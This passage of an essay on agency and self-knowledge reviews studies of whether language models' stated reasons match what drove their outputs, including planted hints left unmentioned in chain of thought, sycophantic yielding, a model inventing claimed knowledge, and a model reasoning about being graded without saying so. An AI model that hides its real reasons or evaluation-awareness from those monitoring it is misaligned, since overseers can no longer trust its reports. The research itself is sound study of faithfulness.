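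The moral psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people stories about harmless violations of taboos, such as a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and using contraception. Many people condemned the siblings and gave many reasons. They dropped each reason when the interviewer showed that it didn't fit the story, but they seldom changed their verdict. Haidt concluded that a quick feeling usually produces the moral judgment and that people mostly reason afterwards, to defend it. If the same is true of actions, people's reasons may play just as little part in producing them.

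Sandis accepts that the reasons people gave in Haidt's interviews did not produce their judgments, but he denies that disgust was the hidden "real reason". He thinks their judgments had a cause but no reason. Shanks and Newell suggest that some quick moral judgments may rest on a single consideration, in which case there was no long chain of reasoning for the person to be unaware of. A judgment is also not an action. If one of Haidt's participants reported the siblings to the police, her reason would be that she thought they had done wrong, whatever had led her to think so.

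Doris (2018), in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, develops the worry furthest. Candidates may gain several percentage points from being listed first on a ballot. Doris imagines an undecided voter who chooses "Candidate Creepy" and thinks she is helping to make her country great again. If the names had been in a different order, she would have voted for his rival. Doris calls the ballot order a "defeater", a cause that explains what someone did but that they would not accept as a reason for doing it. Weakness of will usually doesn't involve a defeater. A man who eats a doughnut against his better judgment wants something tasty, and he can recognize that as a reason even while he regrets eating it.

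The skeptic then argues that someone whose behavior depends on a defeater has not exercised agency. On this view, we may credit people with agency only if we can confidently rule out defeaters, and we never can. The ballot figures show that name order swayed some voters, but not which ones. That is enough for the skeptic's argument, because any given voter might have been swayed.

Doris thinks that nobody knows how often defeaters occur and that the skeptic doesn't need to know. He answers the complaint that such effects are small by comparing them with effects in medicine. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the link between taking aspirin regularly and a lower risk of heart attack is 0.02, and the link between ever having smoked and getting lung cancer within 25 years is 0.08. Influences of that size still change the outcome for some people, and several may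 combine in one decision.

Doris is concerned with morally responsible agency, which he distinguishes from the simpler kind that a puppy has. So even if his skeptic were right about the voter's responsibility, she would still have marked her ballot on purpose. Doris also disagrees with the skeptic. He thinks people exercise agency when their behavior expresses their values, whether or not they know it. Someone who speaks out of cruelty but believes he is only being honest can still be responsible for the hurt he causes. We detect values by watching people over time, because a long pattern of behavior that fits a value is unlikely to be coincidence. Doris thus keeps human agency by dropping the requirement of accurate self-knowledge, much as we should if the parity argument is right.

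### What lies behind a reason

Sandis thinks that much of the research on confabulation confuses the considerations on which people act with the facts that explain why those considerations moved them. He discusses a market study from the 1950s in which researchers gave housewives the same detergent in three different boxes. After a few weeks, the women reported that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and that the one in the mostly blue box left clothes looking dirty. They overwhelmingly liked the third. The colors explain why the women formed these opinions, but a woman who then bought the third kind would have bought it because she thought it was the best, and the box would have affected her choice only by giving her that opinion.

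Sandis also imagines Frank, who hires Arno instead of Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster. The belief may be false, and Frank holds it only because of a bias he doesn't know he has, but he can still be right that this belief was his reason for hiring Arno. In the causal theory's terms (Sandis does not think of reasons as mental states), the bias distorted how Frank came to have his reason. The right-way condition concerns how the reason then leads to the behavior, and nothing unusual happened there. The same would be true of the voter if seeing a candidate's name first made her think better of him.

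This reply succeeds only when the influence works by changing what the person believes. In another version that Sandis mentions, Frank thinks the two applicants are equally good and believes he is choosing at random, but his bias determines the choice. He hires Arno on purpose, but none of his reasons explains why he picked Arno over Maureen. Sandis says the data confirm that influences such as packaging and position work through people's beliefs, but the stocking survey can't show this.

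Besides overlooking the background, people sometimes get their own reasons wrong. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* (2018) argues that people have a rational obligation to explain their attitudes by the reasons that moved them, and that they confabulate because they want to have met it. If so, a person who defends the wrong photograph is trying to answer the question that Sandis thinks people usually get right.

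### Do people typically act for their reasons?

Borg (2022), in *In Defence of Individual Rationality*, defends the everyday view that people generally do things because of what they believe and want. Her opponents point to puzzles that most people answer quickly and wrongly. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Borg suggests that they read the puzzle as a more practical question about what they would have to pay for the bat after buying the ball. That reading seems strained, but her wider view can hold without it. Someone who answers "10 cents" because she thinks it is correct has acted for a reason, even though she got the sum wrong.

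Borg also argues that rules of thumb can be a rational response to evidence, even though they use only some of it. A buyer who has settled on a Honda and skips the advertisements for Toyotas may miss something, but he saves his attention for other decisions. In *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, an interview with Mölder (2025), Borg acknowledged that this argument would not apply to a habit that ignored evidence altogether.

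Borg's claim is about what people typically do, and she allows exceptions. That is enough to resist the conclusion that people rarely act for reasons, but Doris's skeptic asks how we can be sure in any particular case. May (2018), in *A Limited Skeptical Threat*, replies that influences on behavior tend to be either strong or arbitrary, and seldom both. Being in a hurry strongly affects whether people help a stranger, but many would willingly cite it as a reason. Queasiness is an arbitrary influence on moral judgment. It may make stealing seem slightly worse, but most people who don't embezzle refrain because they think it is wrong.

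The skeptic can retreat to the claim that a defeater is always possible. May objects that nobody needs experiments to establish that, and that we then couldn't know either that the voter had acted for good reasons or that she hadn't. Doris holds that the experiments make hidden influences a serious possibility, unlike the evil demon of philosophical thought experiments. Such influences may still be unlikely in a given case.

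The skeptic is in any case a poor ally for a defender of parity, who needs people to fail a test and nevertheless act.

Newell and Shanks find little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. They judge the evidence by whether the tests of awareness are reliable and sensitive, come as close as possible to the decision, and cover what actually drove it. For example, a woman may order spinach because she believes it is healthy, having forgotten that her mother told her so. The forgotten lesson helps explain her belief, but she is aware of the belief she acted on. Newell and Shanks also cite later studies that contradict Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain their own responses no better than observers do.

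Other researchers think this goes too far. Sher and Winkielman (2014) say that the review understates the evidence for unconscious influence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues, in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agree that nobody has shown that an intelligent unconscious mind exists, but warn readers not to conclude that there are no unconscious influences. Dewey, in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, makes a related objection to a 2023 book by Newell and Shanks. A single success shows that people can report a mental process, but showing that they can't requires failures under many favorable conditions. Evidence for unreportable processes is therefore harder to collect even if such processes are common, and Dewey thinks Newell and Shanks mistake a lack of evidence for evidence that these processes don't exist.

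### Ties, plans and skills

Most of the findings come from choices between options that differed little: identical stockings, the faces of strangers, or the moment to bend a finger. In a near tie, a slight influence can settle the outcome without overriding any reason. The same influence would not change the outcome if the person had much stronger reasons for one option. Elections seem to follow this pattern. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai, whose study of California elections Borg cites, found that the order of names in general elections affected minor-party candidates but had no detectable effect on major-party candidates, about whom most voters presumably had firmer views.

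A near tie can still matter a great deal, as Frank's decision did to Maureen. Strong opinions also offer only partial protection, at least where explanations are concerned. In a Swedish survey that Doris describes, experimenters reversed some of people's answers to moral questions. Even when the original answer had been at the very end of the scale, people didn't correct the reversal almost a third of the time. This shows how poorly they kept track of an answer they had just given, but not how they had formed the opinion or whether they would have acted on its opposite.

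Long-planned actions provide better evidence of what guides behavior. In the interview with Mölder, Borg uses an example from Jerry Fodor. Someone telephones to invite her to give a lecture, and she says she will be on the 3 p.m. flight next Thursday. From this, each can predict that the other will be at the airport. If one of them isn't there, a problem with the airline or traffic is a more likely cause than a mistake about what the other person intended.

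Between the call and the flight, the traveler has to pack, set an alarm, and find another way to the airport if her train doesn't run. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these steps all served the same end without her intention influencing them. A long plan can therefore be strong evidence that someone's behavior meets a production condition such as continuing guidance. It is weaker evidence of why the traveler accepted the invitation. She may believe that she wanted to share her research when she mainly wanted to impress a rival.

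Skilled action raises a different problem because it can be intentional yet fail strict versions of both the conscious-initiation and report conditions. A pianist playing a fast passage doesn't consciously start each finger movement and could hardly give a separate reason for each note, yet she is playing the piece intentionally. Shanks and Newell don't think she decides to play each note. They also caution that skilled people may know more than they seem to. Careful questioning of people catching balls has revealed rich and accurate knowledge of the cues that indicate whether to run forward or back.

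Habits may be the best place to look for intentional behavior that isn't sensitive to reasons. Shanks and Newell describe hungry rats that kept pressing a lever for food pellets even after experimenters had paired the pellets with poison. A human example might be a driver who sets out for the airport on a Saturday but turns toward his office, as he does every weekday. He signals and steers smoothly, so the turn isn't a spasm, but he would probably say he hadn't meant to go that way. If we believe him, he did not drive toward the office intentionally, as the sensitivity condition implies. The pianist's fingers may also move by habit, but she would stop if the conductor did, so her performance as a whole is still sensitive to reasons.

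### Failing sometimes and failing always

Suppose the clerk and two AI agents have each deleted 100 files. Investigators somehow know which deletions would not have happened if the customer's case had still been open, and which explanations were correct. The numbers here are invented.

| | Would have spared the file if the case had been open | Explained the deletion correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
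| Agent A | 95 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Agent B | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The clerk explained 30 deletions wrongly. If even one of those was intentional, action does not require a correct explanation, and agent A's 100 wrong explanations don't show that it failed to act. But the clerk can usually explain her deletions, whereas the table gives no evidence that agent A can explain its own. A manager would have good reason to care about that difference even if both of them act.

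The clerk also deleted five files that she would have deleted even if the case had been open. Suppose she was clearing files out of habit, like the driver who turned toward his office. If we say that she didn't delete those five intentionally, they don't refute the sensitivity condition, and agent B fails it every time. If we say that she did, the strict form of the condition is false. A critic could then require only that the agent *usually* respond to reasons in that kind of task. The clerk and agent A meet this weaker condition, but agent B does not.

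Even if nobody could tell which five deletions were insensitive to the customer's case, a deletion picked at random would still be 95 percent likely to be sensitive to it. That probability is high enough for most purposes, though perhaps not for firing her over a single file. Doris's skeptic would point out that nobody has such figures for real people.

Someone defending agent B by parity would have to find people who never respond to reasons in some whole area of life but still act intentionally in it. The experiments include no such people. The shoppers would presumably have rejected a pair of stockings with a hole in it, and Libet's students could keep their hands still.

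## Do language models' stated reasons match what drove their outputs?

In the invented comparison with the clerk, Agent A usually spared a file when there was good reason to, but never explained a deletion correctly. Researchers can measure how closely real language models resemble Agent A by comparing the reason a model gives with a separate estimate of what drove its output, as Nisbett and Wilson did for people in their study of stockings.

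In a study published in 2025, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced the activations behind its answer. One pathway estimated the sum, another determined from the 6 and the 9 that it had to end in 5, and together they produced 95. But when asked how it got this answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add in some other way.

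The model gave a false description of how it calculated, which is different from giving a false reason for doing something. People who add 36 and 59 can't report what their neurons did either. Whether a model can name the considerations that decided a choice matters more for the report condition.

### Hints and positions

Early studies planted a clue in the prompt and checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who reordered the options in their sample questions so that the answer was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern on new questions, but their reasoning never mentioned it. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put an answer in the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned this hint only about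 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

Similar failures occur without a planted clue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that some models argued plausibly for "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked separately whether Y is bigger than X. The rate of such contradictions reached 13 percent in one model but was 0.04 percent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

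Position also sways some models, as it did the stocking shoppers. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose one baby name from each pair, and showed each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name 82 percent of the time, and the other four did so 51 to 57 percent of the time. Unlike the stocking experiment, the study did not compare stated reasons with the effect of position.

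Reasoning before choosing does not necessarily make a model less biased by the position of the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had four small models explain their reasoning before they chose. The position bias grew stronger in three of them and changed direction in the fourth. The paper suggests that the reasoning may rationalize the bias, but these results cover only the models' choices, not their written explanations.

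### Choosing between two drugs

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared models' choices with their stated reasons. They had models choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither option was better on all of them. The model had to reply with its choice and the most important attribute, for example "A. Safety."

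The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in one setting with extended reasoning and one with little or none. To estimate what moved a model, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a choice between two options, to its answers on 400 problems. Each problem came in four versions that varied the order of the options and attributes, and the model answered every version three times. The formula is:

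log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

*p* is the probability of choosing option A. Each *d* is the difference between the options on one attribute, with low, medium and high coded as −1, 0 and 1. Each β is the weight that the model's choices imply for that attribute, and β₀ is any general leaning toward A. The table gives a worked example with invented weights and β₀ = 0.

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
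|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | High | Medium | +1 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Adherence | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Safety | Low | High | −2 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Durability | Low | Medium | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The contributions add up to −1.3, which gives drug A a probability of about 21 percent, so the regression predicts B. Safety contributes most to that prediction, so it counts as the "driver". Efficacy has a larger weight, but the drugs differ less on it. If the model replied "B. Durability", its stated reason would not match the driver.

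On 100 new problems of each type, the regression predicted 80.4 percent of the models' choices, compared with 69.2 percent for a rule that weighted all attributes equally. The attribute the model named matched the driver only 61.0 percent of the time. Results ranged from 37 percent for GPT-5-nano, using minimal reasoning to choose software, to 85 percent for GPT-5-mini, using more reasoning to choose policies. Extended reasoning was associated with higher match rates in every family except Ministral, where it was associated with lower ones.

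The 61 percent is easy to misread. Freedman and Toni define the driver by the choice that the regression predicted. If the model picks the other option, it will normally name an attribute that favors that option, which counts as a mismatch even if it is accurate. Since the regression got about a fifth of the choices wrong, this could account for around half of the mismatches. But some matches require no self-knowledge. In about a quarter of the pairings that the design allows, only one attribute favors each option, so a model would be right just by naming the attribute that favors its choice.

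Many of the remaining mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. When Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the choice the model made, the stated attribute differed from the driver in 42 percent of the cases where the top two attributes' contributions were closest, but in only 11 percent of the cases where they were furthest apart. Someone who takes a job almost equally for its salary and its short commute has hardly confabulated if she mentions only the commute.

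The regression is only an estimate, so Freedman and Toni also tested it by changing the problems. In 314 cases where the stated attribute and the driver differed, removing the driver changed the model's choice 59 percent of the time, and removing the stated attribute changed it 36 percent. The regression had therefore usually found the more influential attribute, although the stated one may often have mattered too. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, because across the main experiments two answers to versions of the same problem agreed only about 73 percent of the time.

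When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in fewer than 1 percent of their answers, so they were not naming attributes at random. But their stated reasons may not have drawn on any information about their own decisions. In a separate conversation, Freedman and Toni asked the same models to score how decisive each difference between the options was, without making a choice. The top-scoring attribute matched the attribute that drove the choice 61.3 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the reasons the models gave for their actual choices. Nisbett and Wilson similarly claimed that people explain their own responses no better than observers do.

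Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs", meaning they choose as if they had fairly stable priorities but can only partly put them into words. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that having a belief depends on stable patterns in behavior, not on what is inside the system. Anyone who accepts that view has some reason to think the models have something like preferences to act on. But the evidence comes from small 2025 models making artificial choices, and stronger models may do better or worse.

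### Nearly the same reasoning for opposite answers

A model's stated reason might also fail to explain its decision because the model would have written much the same thing whatever it decided. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with 200 factual questions and eight models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. Each model saw a document that gave a false answer. In one condition, the model answered before seeing the document. In another, it was instructed to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

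In 71 cases involving obscure subjects, a model accepted the false answer in one condition and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", then used a program to score how similar the two pieces of reasoning were in meaning. These pairs averaged 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs that reached the same answer and 0.140 for pairs about unrelated questions. Reasoning for opposite answers was therefore 96 percent as similar as reasoning for the same answer.

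For example, the false document described Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly accepted this claim in one condition and rejected it in the other. Both times, it wrote that Seki was a Japanese astronomer and guitar teacher who helped discover a comet in 1965. When it partly accepted the claim, it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician.

Jeripity Venkata recommends that people who monitor models pay less attention to a model's argument and more to how confident it says it is. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On obscure subjects, these ratings were slightly higher when the model had known the fact beforehand, and they helped predict whether it would accept the false answer. But whether the model had known the fact accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in confidence.

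The 96 percent figure is weaker evidence of invented reasons than it appears. Jeripity Venkata removed the phrases that tell a reader which source the model relied on, and that source may be what changed. The instructions also differed between conditions. A juror might recite the same evidence in two trials but vote differently because the judges set different standards of proof. Her explanation would be incomplete only if it left out the standard. As in the choice blindness experiments, similar wording doesn't show that an explanation is false.

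GPT-4o was also an exception. When its answer changed, its reasoning changed clearly too, from citing specific facts to stating that it lacked specific knowledge. This result rests on 12 pairs, and the other models had 3 to 13 each, so the comparison between models is uncertain.

The study did find some plain confabulation. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, but no such village exists. Jeripity Venkata estimates that Llama claimed independent knowledge of this kind in about 9 percent of the cases where it accepted a false answer.

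### Reporting preferences learned from examples

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided much of the guesswork about what drove a choice by giving models new preferences. They made up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a condo. How much he cared about each of five attributes, such as ceiling height, was set by a random weight between −100 and 100, so he was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 of each character's choices without showing the models the weights.

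Both models largely followed the weights when making new choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked them to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reports correlated with the weights implied by the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their choices, because those were in other conversations.

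Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to about 0.75. The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues cite about 0.80 as the highest correlation found in people, though some studies have found people's reports to be much less accurate. The models came close to 0.80 only after this training.

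A model's report can be accurate even if it doesn't come from observing a decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model that learned to choose like Macbeth may also have stored a fact about what Macbeth wants, which it later retrieves. Plunkett and colleagues leave this possibility open. Such a model could still satisfy the report condition, as a shopper could by guessing her reason correctly. The experiment also tested whether models knew their general preferences. A model might know that it usually cares about ceilings and still misstate why it chose a particular condo.

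### When a test mistakes copying for reasoning

Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects what produced the output. A common test is to introduce errors into a chain of thought. If errors in a step make the model's final answer worse, the step seems to have mattered. Garcia (2026) shows in *The Last Word Often Wins* how this test can go wrong. Worked solutions in popular sets of math problems often end with a line such as "The answer is 24." A model that reads the solution can copy this number without using any of the earlier steps.

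The small model Qwen 2.5-3B seems to have relied more on the line that stated the answer than on the reasoning near the end of a solution. Errors in the last third cut its accuracy from 97 to 21 percent, whereas errors in the first or middle third did not lower it. But when Garcia removed only the line that stated the answer, errors in the last third lowered accuracy by just 4 percentage points.

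In another experiment, Garcia varied the steps and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each condition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong steps | 95 | 2 |

Correct steps helped somewhat when the last line was wrong, but the last line mattered far more. Its effect fades in larger models. When correct steps ended in a wrong answer, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong answer every time, but the 32-billion-parameter version did so only 1 percent of the time. Garcia recommends that, before drawing conclusions, researchers check whether the model can answer from the question alone, note where the solution states the answer, and introduce errors at every position.

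These tests concern reasoning that a model reads. Garcia found that when models wrote their own reasoning, they had settled on the answer early in fewer than 5 percent of cases. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews other work, which found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to solve the task. The share of reasoning that is merely for show therefore probably depends on how hard the problem is.

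Introducing errors shows whether the written steps help cause the answer, while Freedman and Toni's comparison shows whether a stated reason is true. A model might invent an argument for drug B and then choose B because of it. That argument would have helped cause the choice but might still misstate what made the model favor B to begin with.

Removing a reason to see whether the answer changes has its own weakness, because it can miss reasons that influenced the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used this test on medical models and found that only 19 percent of the symptoms they cited, and 32 percent of the anatomical findings, drove the answer. But when several findings are each enough for a diagnosis, removing any one of them changes nothing. Similarly, Larry might have gone to the barber's for either the haircut or the cream soda alone, but that wouldn't show that neither influenced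 him.

Planted hints are a narrow test too, because the researcher decides in advance which influence to look for. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from odd behavior in realistic conversations and edits the prompt to find its cause. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce. When the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in one of 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled it. Editing the prompt measures an influence without relying on the model's explanation, so researchers can use the result to check that explanation.

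### Results from newer models

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with public parameters, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2. The models saw signs of the user's views, then answered questions on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees. Sometimes a summary stated the views outright, and sometimes the model had to infer them from emails or browsing history. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned.

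When a model's answer followed the user's views, Gema and colleagues checked whether its chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views. All 15 models recorded this less often when they had to infer the views, and less often when the information came from a tool than from a message. This second difference ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate it. This matters for agents like the one tidying the shared folder, because they get much of their information from tools. Gema and colleagues note that they measured what the reasoning recorded, not whether it caused the answer.

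Outsiders can't easily run such tests on the newest closed models, because they often can't read the models' full reasoning. The makers have more access. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Mythos 5 often reasons about being graded and does not always put this reasoning into words. Freedman and Toni's method needs only choices and stated reasons, so outsiders could apply it to closed models.

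### What a mismatch establishes

When a model's stated reason is durability but safety decided its choice, the model fails the report condition that time. A critic who thinks action requires correct self-report can cite this failure. But people fail the condition too, and a model whose stated reason is usually correct is more like the clerk than agent A.

The mismatch doesn't show how the choice came about. Larry could be wrong about why he went to the barber's and still go in on purpose. Likewise, the model may have misstated its reason without its choice being deviant. An agent could also correctly explain a choice that came about in the wrong way, as when Davidson's climber admits that he wanted to be rid of the weight.

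To test a production condition, researchers have to change the reasons and see whether the behavior changes accordingly. Freedman and Toni did this to a limited extent by removing attributes from the problems, and the models' choices changed. But they counted how often choices changed without checking whether each change made sense given the remaining attributes, and a one-line answer gives a model no chance to adjust partway through. Their data therefore don't show whether anything in these models guides behavior the way an intention guides a person's movements.

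## Can language models tell their own choices from ones attributed to them?

A model can misstate its reason for a choice and still know which option it chose. In choice blindness, people lose track of the choice itself. Researchers have tested language models in similar ways, by telling a model that it chose something it didn't, or by inserting words into its reply and asking whether it meant to say them.

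### Wu's swapped answers

Developers train many language models partly on human judgments about which of two answers is better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people who make such judgments would notice if someone reversed them. Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to pick the better answer in 20 pairs of AI-written answers. In ten of the 20 rounds, the next page showed one answer, labeled as the participant's choice, and asked for a justification. In four of those ten, it was the answer the participant had rejected. The other answer was no longer on the screen, and neither was labeled A or B, so participants had to rely on memory.

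The participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and let the other 91 percent pass, which is close to the rate in the original experiment with faces. For example, one participant picked an answer about how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil. The page then showed the rival answer instead, which said Lucifer was a planet and the brightest thing in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised it as specific and accurate, and repeated the claim about brightness.

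As in earlier studies, some people noticed more than they said. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote in the justification box that the answer shown wasn't the one they had picked. Eleven people did so at least once. Another nine never objected but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Many participants probably didn't care much about their choices, since participants agreed with earlier raters of the same pairs only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

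Wu also examined where the content of each justification came from. Language models sorted the content by source, and Wu then had the results checked by hand.

| What the justification drew on | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It said that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details of the answer the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the answer on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
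| General praise that could fit either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

In the 69 cases, people didn't report the swap but explained their original choice. One participant wrote that the answer gave more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true of the answer they had picked but not of the one they were shown. They could hardly have gotten this from the answer shown, so they must have remembered it. This is good evidence that the participant had made a choice and remembered something about it. It is weaker evidence that the detail about Columbus decided the choice, because people can remember details that didn't influence them.

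Only the 42 cases clearly show people adopting the substitute as their own and finding reasons for it. The headline figure of 91 percent therefore includes several kinds of cases, and outright confabulation about the wrong answer accounts for less than a quarter of it.

### Fifteen models with the record in view

Wu gave fifteen language models 200 pairs of answers of the same kind. Each model first picked an answer and explained why. Wu then calmly replied as if the model had picked the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted this false attribution at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1 and 33 percent of the time. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 first called an answer unhelpful and repetitive. When Wu replied as if it had picked that answer, the model defended the answer as focused and clear.

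The models seem to have done far better than the people, but their first reply, with their choice and reasons, was still in the text they were working from. A person in the same position would have a note in her own handwriting saying that she chose B because A was repetitive. If someone then told her that she had preferred A, she could correct him from the note alone, as a stranger could, without any insight into herself.

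Wu tested how much the written reasons mattered by having the models first give only the letter of their choice. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false attribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, and the paper's claim that blindness rose to "over 50%" is based on this model alone. Six models still detected nearly every false attribution, and one did better without its reasons.

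Wu concludes that some models detect the error by shallow text matching rather than by monitoring themselves. That may be right, but DeepSeek-R1 accepted the opposite choice while its own letter was still in view, so it didn't lack a record of what it had chosen. The model resembles the people in the study by Sagana and colleagues, who remembered their original ratings but didn't use them when explaining false ones. Some models may also have treated the question as a request to argue for the other answer, and complied.

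Deleting the letter as well would not make the two tests equal, because a person who loses her note still remembers choosing. Without the transcript, a model has nothing left of that choice and can only judge the pair again. It might well reach the same verdict, but that would show a stable preference rather than a memory.

In another condition, Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent across thirteen models, leaving out two for which a coding error had mixed pressure with false attribution. Giving in to pressure is a different failing from choice blindness, since someone who changes her vote because her boss disagrees still knows how she first voted. Most of these models had readily corrected Wu about their choice when there was no pressure. Wu put no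 such pressure on the human participants, so there is no human rate to compare. Models don't always yield so easily, and whose answer they are told it is can affect whether they do. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that one model stuck to answers shown as its own but not to answers attributed to another model.

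### "Did you mean to say that?"

A better way to test whether a model can use anything besides the transcript is to change its internal state while keeping the text the same. Jack Lindsey (2025) did this with several Claude models at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey gave the model a sentence, perhaps about a crooked painting, and asked for the word it brought to mind. Lindsey then filled in the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident.

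The models typically correctly called it an accident. This baseline result doesn't require introspection, because "bread" is a strange response to a crooked painting and anyone reading the conversation might suspect a mistake.

Lindsey then altered the model's earlier activations to match the word "bread". He recorded the model's activations when someone asked it about bread, and subtracted its average activations for a range of other words. The remaining pattern roughly represents the concept of bread, and adding it to a model's activations makes the model more likely to talk about bread. Lindsey added the pattern while the model was processing the sentence about the painting, before "bread" appeared in its reply. The model was then significantly less likely to call the word an accident, although the conversation was unchanged.

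To check whether the added pattern just biased the model toward bread or toward saying yes, Lindsey added the same pattern later, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word. This had no similar effect. The concept had to be present before the word for the model to accept the word as intended. The models could still repeat the original sentence, so the pattern hadn't erased it. Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, and the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested.

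When a model accepted the word, it made up a story about why the word had come to mind. Lindsey had supplied both the word and the concept, so no such story could be true. In one example, the model confidently told a plausible story. In the example with bread, the model seemed to recognize that its story was bizarre and backed away from it.

These results suggest that what a model says it intended can depend on its state before it "spoke", and not just on how the conversation reads afterwards. However, Lindsey had typed the word, so the experiment leaves open whether the state that led the model to claim the word would also have caused the model to produce it.

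Wegner's shared-cursor experiment has a similar structure, with participants taking credit for stops the accomplice had made. In both experiments, a matching thought at the right time produced a mistaken claim of intention. Such claims may still be right when nobody interferes, because the state that makes a model likely to write "bread" also leads it to write "bread". A model that checks its words against that state will then usually be correct.

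A skeptic can accept all of this and still deny that the model is examining itself. The essay *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* points out that models spend most of their training predicting other people's words. A mechanism that notices when a word doesn't fit what came before would be useful for any author's text, and a model need not identify with the character whose lines it writes. Lindsey likewise suspects the mechanism is a narrow consistency check. If so, models may lack a general ability to introspect, but the check can still help them meet the report condition.

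### How reliable is the introspection?

In another experiment, Lindsey told the models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected thought in only about 20 percent of trials, even at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey warns that the ability is "highly unreliable" and that a model may correctly report a thought about shouting but make up the rest of its description, such as how the thought felt.

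The two experiments also worked best at different depths in the network. Patterns added slightly past the halfway point most affected whether Opus 4.1 claimed a written-in word, while the model noticed injected thoughts best when they were added about two-thirds of the way through. A model that does one of these tasks well may therefore do the other poorly.

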